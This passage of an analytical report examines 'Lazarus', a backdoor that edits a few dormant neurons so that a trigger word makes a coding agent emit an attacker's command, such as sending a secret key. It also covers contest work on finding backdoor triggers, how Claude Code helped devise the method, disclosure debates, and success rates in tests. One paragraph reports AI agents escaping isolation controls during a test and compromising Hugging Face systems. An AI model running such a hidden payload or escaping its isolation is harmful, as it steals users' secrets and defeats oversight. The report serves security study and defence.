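Running the large models with exaggerated changes was too expensive for the contestant who had asked about constants. On the last day of the contest, after weeks of studying prompts and internal activity, they examined the weights. Jane Street had changed only parts of the attention mechanism. For each layer, the contestant calculated the main direction of the change and ranked the tokens that matched it best. In three neighbouring layers of the first model, tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out. Given lists of these tokens,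 Google's Gemini suggested patterns to try. When the first model was given a small grid of dots and Os, it replied with notes on each cell and then the next board. The second model, given the same grid, replied only that it looked like a pattern.

Kruger had nearly made the same discovery. His analysis of the first model's weights had also turned up many dots and Os, but he dismissed them as noise and investigated the word "October" instead.

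Even a careful comparison of weights could mislead. For the large models, zxsimon and his friend rented a cluster of graphics processors and exaggerated the changes in selected parts of the network. They concluded that the backdoors probably made the first model repeat "ODE" endlessly, the second "Secret" and the third "REF". They could not find triggers that reliably produced the same output in the original DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to confirm that the behaviour came from the backdoors. But the answer for the first model was the Game of Life, and Jane Street did not disclose the answers for the other two.

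The contestants had two advantages that a company checking a downloaded checkpoint might lack. They knew that each model contained a backdoor, so they kept looking after weeks of failure, and they could get the original weights. The contestant who found the Game of Life trigger left open whether anyone could have found it without those weights.

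## From an AI agent's idea to publication, February to November 2026

In February 2026, the same month that Bullwinkel, Severi and their team published the trigger scanner, their colleague Dimitris Papailiopoulos at Microsoft Research asked Claude Code whether someone could backdoor a language model without retraining it. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and it was running on the model Claude Opus 4.5. According to Zeng and colleagues, the agent found the central idea of Lazarus, which is to edit dormant neurons individually and chain them together to produce a whole command.

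Papailiopoulos may have given the agent part of the approach as well as the goal. Song, citing the website Cyber Security News, reports that Papailiopoulos asked about writing chosen activity directly into the model instead of training it in. TechRadar describes a broader question: whether a backdoor was possible without retraining. If Song's version is right, the request already ruled out most methods attackers had used before, and the agent had to work out which parts of the model to change and how.

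In both versions, a person asked for a backdoor. The headline of Song's article credits Claude Code with finding most of the technique, which matches Microsoft's account, but a reader could easily take it to mean that an AI had started hacking on its own. The episode is evidence of what a model can work out when a researcher gives it an attacker's task, but not that it would take one up unprompted.

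### What Claude Code contributed

Zeng and colleagues describe the AI agent's role differently across the paper. In the abstract and a passage on disclosure, they write that Claude Code made the discovery autonomously, but where they introduce the method, they credit "a targeted use of Claude Code". Near the end, they write that AI coding agents assisted the development of Lazarus, and in a footnote they credit Opus 4.5 with an early version of it. ITPro quotes a Microsoft post saying that Claude Code "discovered most of this threat autonomously". According to TechRadar, the agent identified dormant neurons as something an attacker could use and refined the attack over several experiments, and Papailiopoulos then tested it.

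These descriptions are consistent if "autonomously" refers to the agent's work after it received the question. Papailiopoulos chose the goal, while the agent chose a method and got an early version working. It is harder to tell how much he steered it between experiments. An agent could reach the same early version working alone or with a researcher correcting it after every failure, but most people would call only the first case autonomous.

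The accounts also differ on the date. Zeng and colleagues give February three times. Digg, a news site that summarised Papailiopoulos's posts about the work, gives March and says the agent needed about 30 minutes. The posts may refer to a later session, or one of the dates may be wrong. February seems more reliable because it comes from a paper that five people signed. Half an hour is plausible for a first working version, since the edit needs little computing and an agent can run several experiments on a small model in that time. But the figure comes from a summary of social media posts, and it can't cover the finished method, which took months.

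How impressive the discovery was depends partly on how much of it was new. Zeng and colleagues call the use of dormant neurons "a natural idea", given earlier findings that many neurons in a language model are inactive on any particular input. Earlier attacks had edited weights directly or hidden backdoors in rarely used parts of a model. In 2018 another group proposed a defence that removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then retrains the network. Much of this work may well have been in Opus 4.5's training data.

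The agent probably combined known ideas instead of inventing something from nothing. That is still worrying for defenders, because the ideas had been public for years and a general-purpose coding agent turned them into a workable attack on current models soon after someone asked.

### The months of follow-up

An early version that works on one model might depend on a quirk of that model, or it might damage the model's ordinary behaviour so badly that any user would notice. Papailiopoulos's experiment grew into a full study with four other people. Yuchen Zeng and Eric Horvitz also work at Microsoft Research, and Giorgio Severi and Blake Bullwinkel belong to the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

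They defined dormant neurons mathematically, so that they could measure dormancy instead of judging it by eye. They then proved, under stated assumptions, that editing about one neuron per token is enough to produce a chosen command, and that the edit can leave the model's ordinary predictions almost unchanged. The proof suggests that the weakness comes from how these models are built rather than from a fluke in one checkpoint, which would have been much less serious.

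The researchers also ran a broad set of tests on three models, with triggers both in users' requests and in text that tools returned. Because agent programs expect commands in different formats, the team tested whether a single edit could produce the right format for several programs, including one not used to prepare the edit. They also gave edited models math problems and terminal tasks without the trigger, to see whether the models had become noticeably worse.

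Finally, to develop defences, the researchers collected more than 200 edited and unedited checkpoints. AI had a large part in this work, as well as in the discovery. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the checkpoints, and the researchers studied how AI models recognised the edits so that they could build a reusable detector. Zeng and colleagues call these defences "agent built".

Neither of the two auditing models was available in February, so that part of the study must have come late. The paper also discusses the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, which appeared in October, so the authors were still revising shortly before they published. They took more than eight months to get from the agent's idea to a paper.

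### Private sharing, then publication

Researchers who find a serious flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish after an agreed period, often 45 or 90 days, so that the maker has time to release a fix. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Computer emergency response teams, or CERTs, help with it, for instance by passing the report to every company whose products have the flaw.

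Zeng and colleagues similarly shared the finding with security teams at Microsoft and at unnamed outside organisations, and kept working on it before they told the public.

The paper, which describes a backdoor that stays hidden until certain words trigger it, came out on 10 November along with two Microsoft posts. Papailiopoulos's post on the Microsoft Research blog has the same title as the paper. About two hours later, Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the team that tracks attackers, published a post for security staff. Song notes that this guidance contains no indicators of compromise, such as file hashes, malicious domains and attackers' network addresses, which defenders normally load into their security tools after an attack.

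There was no known attack to take such details from. That is only mildly reassuring, since few people compare a checkpoint's weights with the original and an early attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

A software company can usually fix a flaw in its code and send its customers an update. Lazarus has no equivalent fix, because dormant neurons occur in normal models and the people who fine-tune or compress open-weight models need to be able to change the weights. A few months of secrecy could give the researchers time to build detectors and write advice, but not to remove the weakness from models already in use.

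It is also unclear whom a researcher should warn. A flaw in a web browser can be reported to the browser's developer, whereas an attack that works on models from NVIDIA, Alibaba and Google concerns all three developers, the hubs that host copies of their models and thousands of people who modify those copies. A researcher can privately warn the large organisations, but most of the others will learn of the problem only when it becomes public.

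### The case for using AI agents to find vulnerabilities

Zeng and colleagues present Lazarus as an example of how they think security research should work, with AI agents looking for new kinds of attack and human researchers then studying each one, assessing its severity and developing defences. They want the organisations that build and host models to search continuously, together with security teams and AI safety researchers, and to maintain lasting research programmes instead of reacting to one discovery at a time. For severe vulnerabilities, they recommend analysing the problem confidentially and working on defences before publishing, as CERTs do.

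It makes sense for defenders to ask AI agents for attacks before criminals do. An agent that can find an attack for a Microsoft researcher can probably find it for a criminal who asks the same question, and defenders can't prevent every such request. The search may also help with the defence. During the months of follow-up, the team found that leading AI agents could recognise traces of the edit in a model's weights, which gave the researchers a way to look for the attack.

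A single success cannot show how often these searches succeed, though, because researchers rarely publish failed ones. Papailiopoulos also knew enough about language models to ask a promising question and recognise a useful answer. Someone without that knowledge might have received ten plausible ideas without being able to tell which worked.

If Digg's figure is roughly right, the agent took half an hour to produce an idea that then occupied five researchers for months. A company that ran such searches every day could soon have far more possible vulnerabilities than its staff could study, and it would have to choose which ones to pursue before knowing how serious they were. Agents could do some of the research, as they did with the detectors for Lazarus, but people would still need to check the results.

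Confidentiality raises a similar difficulty, because how much is needed depends on severity. Zeng and colleagues write that it "may be needed" in some cases, which leaves room for judgement. For Lazarus, severity depends mostly on the agent's permissions, which differ between users.

### Whether publication helps attackers

The paper explains the attack in detail, and a coding assistant could help an attacker turn that explanation into a working edit without much knowledge of how neural networks operate. Zeng and colleagues partly concede this, writing that modern coding assistants "can lower the practical barriers to engineering weight-level attacks", and add that the same tools are useful for defence.

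Attackers already use these assistants. The paper cites a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude Code to automate parts of their attacks. An AI company can train its model to refuse malicious requests, but an attacker can claim to be a security researcher and may word the request much as a real researcher would.

Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. According to Song, Microsoft explained that any machine with enough memory to run a model can also edit it this way. For a model of Nemotron's size, that includes many ordinary gaming computers. Far fewer people could carry out an attack that required a full training run.

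The main remaining barrier is access to a checkpoint that the victim will run, which an explanation of the edit does not provide. AI agents may weaken this barrier too. Zeng and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off, got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They cite it as an example of agents causing a serious security incident, not of anyone tampering with models. But many people get their checkpoints from Hugging Face, so a similar break-in by someone who wanted to alter models could do a lot of damage.

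Still, secrecy probably would not have protected people for much longer. By November, Opus 4.5 was an old model, and anyone could ask a more capable one the same question. Hu and colleagues had already published a different way of planting commands in agents, and the MIT researchers had shown that a language model could write useful weights directly. A determined attacker might have developed something like Lazarus without Microsoft's paper.

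Defenders, meanwhile, had a lot to gain from knowing about the attack. A hub can't scan its models for a pattern that nobody has described, and a company has little reason to compare a model's weights with the original if it believes that only retraining can plant a backdoor.

Publishing a detector shows attackers what defenders will look for. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not prove a scanner will reliably detect attacks designed to evade it. Attackers can also start as soon as a paper appears, while a large hub may need months to check the models it already hosts.

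Microsoft could have announced the weakness and the warning signs but withheld the full method. This would have slowed less skilled attackers at least a little, but outside researchers would have found it harder to check the results or build better detectors. The warning signs alone also reveal a good deal about how the edit works. There is a strong case for publishing the warning, but the case for publishing the whole method is weaker and depends mainly on whether hubs and companies use the information faster than attackers do.

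## What the edited neurons do

Lazarus changes neurons only in the model's last feed-forward layer. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that represents what it has worked out so far. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. After the last layer, the model converts them into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Zeng and colleagues say they work on the last layer because the list contains richer information about the text by that point, which makes a trigger easier to recognise, and because whatever a neuron adds there affects the scores most directly.

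Given the same text, the earlier layers of an edited model compute exactly what they did before the edit. If an agent is repairing a web server, the model may strongly favor a sensible next command until the edited neurons add their contributions and give a different token the highest score. Unlike some of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a Lazarus model does not reason about deception, because the backdoor only adds a few large numbers near the end of the calculation.

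### The two parts of a neuron

One part of a neuron controls when it is active. It multiplies the numbers in the running list by its own weights and adds up the results. The total roughly measures how well the current context matches some pattern. The neuron becomes active if the total is positive and contributes almost nothing if it is strongly negative. The other part controls what an active neuron adds to the list, and therefore which tokens it makes more likely.

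On ordinary text, an edited neuron adds almost nothing, much as before the edit. When the trigger appears, the neuron pushes one token's score far above the rest.

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "For breakfast she had some", and the only candidates are "toast", "fruit" and "gravel", with scores of 2, 1 and -1. Their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. If an edited neuron adds 8 to the score for "gravel", its probability rises to about 99 per cent. The rest of the model still scores "toast" highest, but "toast" and "fruit" now share less than 1 per cent of the probability.

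A push of 3 would only give "gravel" the same probability as "toast", 42 per cent. That would be nearly useless for a command, because a sequence of seven tokens with a 42 per cent chance each would come out in full about once in 400 attempts. At 99 per cent each, the full sequence would come out more than nine times in ten.

The push therefore has to be very large. TechRadar quotes Papailiopoulos as saying an edited neuron can force any token "by screaming it into the residual stream".

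### What makes a neuron dormant

Zeng and colleagues define dormant neurons by their effect on the model's predictions, which they measure by switching off a whole group of neurons together. News reports, such as Help Net Security's, tend to describe them instead as neurons that rarely activate. But a neuron can activate often without affecting which token the model picks, or rarely but with a large effect when it does.

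Defining dormancy for a group makes sense because two neurons can perform the same function. Removing either one might do no harm, but removing both could damage the model.

The models have many dormant neurons. The researchers switched off 128 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, about 18 times as many as the attack edits, and did the same in Qwen3.6-27B. Both models' predictions hardly changed. The average shift in probability between tokens was at most a little over 2 per cent, according to a standard mathematical bound.

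This measurement applies only to the kinds of text the researchers used. A neuron that does nothing in an English terminal session could still matter in a language or subject missing from their sample. An edit might make the model slightly worse there, though with only six or seven neurons changed, the loss would probably be hard to notice.

If a neuron was dormant before the edit, the model loses little when its original function is replaced, but its new function can still cause problems. The part that controls a neuron's activity varies continuously and rarely reaches exactly zero. When the neuron's effect on the output is very large, even slight activity on ordinary text can shift the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues saw this in some of their edited models, a few of which drifted far from the originals.

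In principle, a defender could use dormancy too, because the 2018 defence of removing inactive neurons might also remove the edited ones. Zeng and colleagues agree that their neurons are candidates for this kind of pruning, but note that this does not prove any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

### Why a longer command takes more neurons

The weights stay the same while a model runs, so an edited neuron pushes the model toward the same token every time it is active. A payload of several tokens therefore needs several neurons, each responding to both the trigger and the part of the payload that the model has already written.

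Suppose someone has edited four neurons so that the word "Tuesday" leads to "gravel with warm milk", and that each of these words is one token. Given the text "On Tuesday, for breakfast she had some", the first neuron activates and the model writes "gravel". The software adds that word to the text and runs the model again. The text now contains "Tuesday" and ends in "gravel", which activates the second neuron, and the model writes "with". The first neuron is now inactive because the text no longer ends at the point where it responds. The third and fourth neurons produce "warm" and "milk" in the same way. After "milk", none of the four neurons responds, and the model generates text normally.

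The neurons don't need any connection to one another, because each new word in the text sets up the next step.

The number of neurons therefore depends on the length of the payload. The same harmless test command took seven neurons in Nemotron and six in Qwen, presumably because the two models split it into tokens differently. The command in Papailiopoulos's demonstration took ten. A payload of a thousand tokens would take about a thousand neurons, so the edit would no longer be small.

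### The theoretical guarantee

Zeng and colleagues prove that one edited neuron per token is enough, with little change to ordinary predictions. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the model's internal state clearly separates contexts with the trigger from ordinary ones. The result about ordinary predictions also requires that the neurons were dormant before the edit, and it holds only for the text that the proof covers.

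The separation has to be simple, because the part of a neuron that controls its activity can only compute a weighted total. That total has to be positive at the neuron's own step in the payload and negative everywhere else. A single neuron could not recognise a trigger that required more complicated logic unless earlier layers had already computed it.

To find out whether real models meet this condition, the researchers trained simple classifiers, which also rely on a weighted total, to tell the two kinds of context apart. The classifiers received only the model's internal state just before the last layer. When the trigger appeared during the agent's work, the classifiers were highly accurate on new tasks after training on only a few examples. When the trigger was in the user's request, their accuracy was lower and improved more gradually with more examples.

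Part of the difference may come from the text around the trigger. The researchers kept the two kinds of context similar in length so that the classifier could not rely on length, but it still did better than chance when they cut the text off just before the trigger. A phrase such as "credit card" is likely to appear in work on payment records, and a classifier can recognise that sort of work before reaching the phrase.

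The evidence for the assumption is therefore good but weaker than the accuracy suggests, because some of that accuracy reflects the type of task. An edited neuron could respond to the same cues in a payment task that never mentions a credit card. In Microsoft's main tests, the complete payload never appeared without the trigger, so any such response was too weak to produce the whole command.

The proof has other limits. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that an attacker can find them with a limited set of examples. It assumes that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas many agents choose with some randomness. It also covers only models in which the last layer's output goes straight into the running list, and some models rescale the output first. The experiments are better evidence than the proof of how dangerous the attack is in practice.

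It would also be hard to remove the weakness by training models differently, because a model that could not detect whether text mentions a credit card, a date or a server's name would be much less useful.

### Triggers in requests and triggers met during work

Zeng and colleagues distinguish query triggers, which appear in the user's request, from observation triggers, which appear later, in a tool's output or the model's own text. In their example of a query trigger, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test and gives the address of a company's payments repository. The agent's first command sends a secret key to an outside server.

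In the paper's example of an observation trigger, the user asks the agent to set up a project and get its tests passing, a request that doesn't identify anyone in particular. The agent runs the tests, as it should. The output happens to include the name of a production database (one that a live service uses), and the agent's next command sends the key.

A query trigger works only if the attacker correctly predicts what the user will type. The backdoor in the first example would not activate if the user opened the project's folder and wrote "fix the failing test" without giving the address. For an observation trigger, the attacker only has to predict something that the agent will come across.

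Observation triggers are probably the more serious problem for testers. Companies usually try out a new model on a test machine, where the name of the production database may never appear. An agent triggered by that name would behave well there and misbehave only on the live system. A common trigger, such as the "connection refused" message in Papailiopoulos's demonstration, would affect far more people, but testers would also be more likely to run into it.

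### Who could make the edit

A threat model describes what an attacker can and can't do. In the Lazarus paper's threat model, the attacker can change a checkpoint's weights before the victim uses it, but can't control the victim's harness, the standing instructions the harness gives the model, or the machine the agent runs on.

These limits matter because harnesses require commands in different formats. One of the harnesses Microsoft used, mini-swe-agent, reads a single block of terminal code. Another, terminus-2, requires a structured record of keystrokes. The same command becomes different tokens in each, so a payload written for one may not work in the other. The attacker has to know or guess which harness the victim uses, or prepare the edit for several. The researchers extended their proof to a list of agents the attacker specifies in advance.

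The attacker also has to choose the trigger and the payload in advance, because they can't change the edited checkpoint once it is on another person's computer. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can rewrite them whenever they stop working. The attack also fails if the user refuses to approve the command.

Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the term "sleeper agent" gives a supply-chain attack "a rather cinematic wardrobe". In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from a supplier. Kirkwood has a point, since the attacker still has to get the altered model to a victim, which is harder for some attackers than for others.

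An outsider can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model and wait for people to download it. Two days after the Lazarus paper, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned checkpoints and datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Two of the Lazarus researchers, Severi and Bullwinkel, also worked on that post. An outsider can't choose who downloads the model, but a query trigger can partly limit who is affected, because the backdoor stays inactive for everyone who never mentions the target. But anyone can inspect a public file, and anyone who can get the original can compare the two.

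An intruder breaks into an organisation and alters a model already in use there. This takes more skill than uploading a file, but the intruder doesn't have to persuade anyone at the organisation to download anything. If staff checked the model only when it arrived, they would miss a later change to the stored copy.

An insider at a model developer may be in the strongest position to attack. They may well know which harness the company uses and what its commands look like, so they would mostly not have to guess, as other attackers usually do. If the company sells access to the model through its own servers, a single edit could reach every customer, and customers could not inspect the weights because they never receive them.

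## How often the backdoor worked in Microsoft's tests

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model reliably writes the whole command when the trigger appears and almost never writes it otherwise. Zeng and colleagues measured both in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They also measured how much the edit changed the models' ordinary predictions.

### How the tests worked

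The researchers started with 1,316 tasks and questions from public benchmarks. Of these, 589 were agent tasks, made up of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The other 727 were questions in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, which a model answers without tools. The team used these questions to help check that the backdoor stayed inactive outside agent work.

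The team ran the unedited models on these tasks and recorded the sessions, including the models' commands and the tools' output. The recordings are short because the agent could call the model only twice per task in the main tests and eight times in a second set. A real job can take hundreds of calls.

The query trigger was a sentence at the start of the user's request saying the task was for someone called Livia. For the observation triggers, the researchers picked text that already occurred in about half of the agent sessions. For Qwen, they chose "django", the name of a popular tool for building websites, and for Nemotron, "yml", a common file extension for configuration files. The payload was a harmless command that prints a short message.

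Most of the published success rates come from replaying these recordings to the edited model. The test software gives the model a session up to the point where the payload should begin, then checks whether the model's top-scoring token is the payload's first token. It then supplies the correct first token, whatever the model predicted, and checks the second. A session counts as a success only if the model predicts every token of the payload. The rates therefore measure what the model would write next, not completed attacks.

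The leakage rate is measured with the same kind of replay, using sessions without the trigger. It is the share of those sessions in which the model's predictions still contain the complete payload.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much each edit changed ordinary predictions by comparing the edited model with the original on text without the trigger. They used KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, which appears as "drift" in the table below. A value of zero means that the two models give identical predictions. A value of 0.01 means that the edited model gives, on average, about 1 per cent less probability to the tokens the original would choose.

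### Success rates in the three models

| Model and neurons edited | Type of test | Where the trigger appeared | Examples used to prepare the edit | Success | Leakage | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 7 | Recorded sessions | During the work | 23 | 98.8% | 0 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron, 7 | Recorded sessions | During the work | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Nemotron, 7 | Recorded sessions, up to eight calls | During the work | Full set | At least 98.6% | 0 | 0.0018 |
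| Nemotron, 7 | Free generation | During the work | 2,405 | 98.7% | 0.14% | Not measured |
| Nemotron, 7 | Free generation | In the request | 2,405 | 98.9% | 0 | Not measured |
| Qwen, 6 | Recorded sessions | During the work | 23 | 51.0% | 0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen, 6 | Recorded sessions | During the work | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Gemma, 7 | Validation sessions | During the work | Over 2,000 | 100% | 0 | 0.0000 |
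| Gemma, 7 | Validation sessions | In the request | Over 2,000 | 98.7% | 0 | 0.0008 |

The attack was most reliable in Nemotron. With only 23 examples, seven of them containing the trigger, the edited model predicted the whole payload in 98.8 per cent of about 1,000 test sessions. Using a hundred times as many examples raised the rate by less than a percentage point. Its main benefit was to cut drift to about an eighth of its earlier level.

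The figure of 23 examples makes the attack look a little easier than it was. The team reduced only the set used for the last stage of preparing the edit. They had already chosen the seven neurons using a much larger set, and they used about 1,200 more examples to choose between versions of the edit. An attacker with only 23 examples in total might have done worse.

Qwen was harder to control. The edit worked in about half of the sessions with 23 examples and in 83.7 per cent with 2,393. Both rates are high enough to worry anyone running the model, but well below the paper's headline figure of 98.8 per cent.

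Part of the gap between the two models probably comes from differences in the tests. Nemotron's preparation examples and test sessions came from the same harness. Qwen's preparation examples came from two harnesses, and its test sessions included a third that was not used in preparation. The Qwen edit succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time on validation sessions, which were more like the preparation examples.

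The drop from 98.2 to 83.7 per cent is more likely to come from the unfamiliar harness, perhaps together with the new instructions, than from unfamiliar tasks. More than half of the test sessions reused tasks from the preparation set, with a different harness or different instructions where possible. On the new tasks alone, the edit succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, though it should have done worse there if it depended on knowing the tasks. The drop is a real limitation for an attacker who has to guess how a victim will run the model.

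The Gemma figures in the table are less informative because they come from the validation sessions that the team used to choose between versions of the edit. The attack worked almost as often on Qwen in validation, but its success rate then fell by about 15 percentage points in the final test. Gemma went through the same broader type of test, with an extra harness, so its validation rates are probably too high as well. The attack clearly works on all three models, but the Qwen results don't support the claim in Zeng and colleagues' abstract that Qwen and Gemma are "equally vulnerable".

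The results were consistent across edits. The team made 18 versions for each combination of model and trigger type, 108 in all. Every version succeeded in at least 90.4 per cent of its validation sessions, and none leaked.

Longer sessions made little difference in Nemotron, where the backdoor's success rate stayed at or above 98.6 per cent when the agent could call the model eight times. The edit was less reliable in the other two models at that length, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be improved. Eight calls are a small part of a long job, so the tests don't show how the backdoor would behave after an agent had worked for several hours.

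The edit does not seem to need a trigger related to the task. The sentence about Livia has nothing to do with the subject of the task, yet on new tasks it worked in 82.1 per cent of Qwen's sessions, almost as often as "django". The "django" result alone could have made the attack look better than it was, because Django is one of the projects whose bugs make up SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen could often have recognised work on Django without relying on the trigger word.

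### What zero leakage means

In the main tests, none of the edited models predicted the complete payload in a recorded session without the trigger. For Nemotron's observation trigger, there were no such leaks in 2,169 sessions. This is a good result for an attacker, but it can't rule out rare leaks. A model that leaked in one session in 1,000 would still show no leaks in a test of that size about 11 per cent of the time.

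The leakage rate is also a poor guide to whether a user would notice something wrong, because it counts only complete payloads. A model could constantly write strange text and still score zero. Zeng and colleagues tested a cruder version of the edit in Nemotron, with the trigger appearing during the work. Its leakage rate was zero, but its drift was 2.8 in the short sessions and 6.9 in the longer ones. This means the tokens the original model would have chosen became, on average, about 17 times less probable in the short sessions and about 1,000 times less probable in the longer ones. Anyone using such a model would probably have seen that it was broken.

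The version in the table had much lower drift. Its highest value was 0.0180, for Nemotron with 23 examples, which means that the original model's choices became a little under 2 per cent less likely on average. The change could be larger in a few places, but the average is small enough that most users would be unlikely to notice.

### From recorded sessions to an agent at work

Replaying recordings is quick and makes models easy to compare, because every version of the edit is tested on the same text. It is also a stricter test than it might seem, because a model whose top choice is correct at every step of the payload would produce the whole payload without help if it always wrote its top choice.

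Many agents choose their tokens with some randomness, however, and a replay doesn't show how often they would choose differently. A replay also places the model at exactly the point where the payload should begin. An agent working by itself has to reach that point, and it might take a different approach to the job and never open the file that contains the trigger.

The main tests also used the same payload in every session, regardless of harness, so in some of the successful sessions a real harness might have ignored the command because it was in the wrong format.

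Zeng and colleagues addressed part of this by letting the edited Nemotron write freely. The model started from a recorded session, wrote up to two responses and received real output from its tools. It wrote the complete payload in 98.9 per cent of the sessions where the trigger was in the request, and in 98.7 per cent of those where it appeared during the work. In total, it failed in 25 of more than 2,000 sessions. For Nemotron, at least, the replays were a good guide to what the model would write.

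Free generation also produced the only leaks, in which the model wrote the payload in sessions that were supposed to be free of it. This happened in about three of 2,169 such sessions (0.14 per cent) with the observation trigger and in none of 2,104 with the query trigger.

Some or all of the three may not have been true leaks. The sessions contained no trigger when the team recorded them, but the model was now writing new text and reading new output from its tools. Nemotron's trigger was "yml", which is common in software projects, so it could easily have appeared in the new material, in which case the backdoor would have been working as intended.

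If the leaks were real, a company that ran 10,000 similar sessions a week would see about 14 unprompted payloads, which would give its security staff a chance to catch the backdoor. A backdoor meant for one target would also sometimes attack other people. But leaks this rare would be very hard to find in a short trial before the model went into use.

Zeng and colleagues published free-generation results only for Nemotron, the model in which the attack already worked best. They counted an attempt as a success if the payload appeared in the model's text, whether or not a harness would have run it. They acknowledge that they still need tests in which triggered models write and act freely to show how far the results apply to complete attacks.

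Whether a complete attack succeeds also depends on how the owner has set up the agent. With a success rate of 98.8 per cent in the tests, the backdoor could lead to a successful attack nearly as often on a machine that runs every command the model writes, but almost never on a well-protected one.

### Whether ordinary benchmarks miss the edit

Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as "invisible to benchmarks". To support this, they compared the original Qwen with two edited copies, one for each type of trigger, on tasks without the trigger. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each model attempted each of 88 Terminal-Bench tasks once and each AIME problem eight times.

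| Test | Original Qwen | Edited, trigger in the request | Edited, trigger during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench tasks solved, of 88 | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| AIME 2025, share of answers correct | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026, share of answers correct | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 problems solved at least once, of 30 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| AIME 2026 problems solved at least once, of 30 | 25 | 24 | 23 |

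On Terminal-Bench, the original model solved 46.6 per cent of the tasks and each edited copy solved 42.0 per cent. The difference is four tasks, which could easily be chance. One bad early decision can make an agent fail a task, so the same model might well gain or lose four tasks on a second run.

The sample is also too small to show that the edit did no harm. If the true success rates were 46.6 and 42.0 per cent, a tester would need roughly 1,900 attempts by each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 88 attempts each, a tester could miss even a loss of 10 percentage points.

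The edited copies scored lower than the original in nine of ten comparisons and the same in the other. This is weaker evidence of a real loss than ten independent comparisons would be, because all ten use the same original scores and some of the AIME results come from the same answers. An unusually good run by the original could explain much of the pattern, but a small real loss seems at least as likely.

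For someone deciding whether to trust a downloaded model, though, the claim mostly holds. A compressed or fine-tuned copy often scores a few points below the original for innocent reasons, so a drop from 41 tasks to 37 would make few people suspect a backdoor and would not help them find one. Lazarus is harder to notice from benchmark scores than the *Sleeper Cell* backdoor, which caused a large fall in one of them.

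However, the team published these comparisons only for Qwen copies prepared with the full set of examples, so the evidence covers less than the claim suggests. The most striking success rate, 98.8 per cent with 23 examples, came from a Nemotron checkpoint whose drift was about seven times higher than that of the Qwen copy with the observation trigger. The Nemotron checkpoint might have done just as well on benchmarks, but the Qwen scores don't show whether it did.

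The team also drew the examples for its edit from a pool that overlapped with the benchmarks, including 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and two-thirds of the AIME problems. Some of those examples served to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so any damage might be greater in subjects the pool did not cover. A company that tested the model on its own private tasks would have a somewhat better chance of noticing a change.

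### Other agent formats

An attacker may not know which harness a victim uses, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether one edit could produce a command in several formats. They prepared an edit to Qwen using examples in 15 formats and a different payload, a command to delete a decoy folder. They then replayed sessions from three harnesses. The model had to predict the command and the surrounding format exactly.

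The backdoor succeeded in 75 per cent of sessions with mini-swe-agent and 26 per cent with terminus-2, both of which used formats from the preparation set. It succeeded in 40 per cent with swe-agent, whose format was not in that set. That figure comes from only 55 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be between the high twenties and the low fifties. None of the sessions without the trigger leaked.

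Surprisingly, the model did better with an unfamiliar format than with one it had seen. The difficulty of the format seems to matter more than familiarity. The terminus-2 format has many brackets, separators and empty fields, and the model has to get all of them right. In 88 of its 96 failures with this format, the model predicted every token of the command correctly but made a mistake in the surrounding structure. It got the command itself right in about 94 per cent of all terminus-2 sessions.

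How reassuring this is for defenders depends on the harness. A strict harness would reject a badly formatted command, and the attack would fail. A more forgiving one might repair a missing bracket and run the command anyway, in which case the 26 per cent figure understates the danger. The test did not run the commands, so it doesn't show which would happen.

This experiment also required editing 60 neurons, about ten times as many as the main Qwen tests, presumably because one edit had to produce the command in many formats. That is still a tiny part of the model, but the paper's headline claim of fewer than ten neurons applies to a short, fixed payload, not to a backdoor that adapts to different agents.

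The edit also changed ordinary predictions more in the unfamiliar harness, where drift was 0.0173, than in the two familiar ones, where it was 0.0003 each. The higher figure is still low, but it suggests that an edit can have smaller side effects in the settings its maker prepared for than in the one where a victim uses the model.

### The live demonstration

Papailiopoulos's demonstration with the faulty web server, which TechRadar describes, comes closest to a complete attack. Its payload was more realistic than the printed message in the main tests, and the server sent the trigger during the job, so nobody had to place the model at the right point in a recording.

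The demonstration shows that the backdoor can work, but not how often, because no count of the agent's attempts or failures has been published. The researcher also chose the model, the task and the trigger. The demonstration was probably repeatable, given Nemotron's results in the free-generation test, but those results are little evidence of how the backdoor would perform in a different model on a task the attacker did not choose.

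Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That criticism is fair for complete attacks, for which there is one demonstration and no success rate, but less fair for the edited models, because thousands of test sessions show that they write the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Security staff don't need a backdoored model to test whether such a command would run on their own systems.

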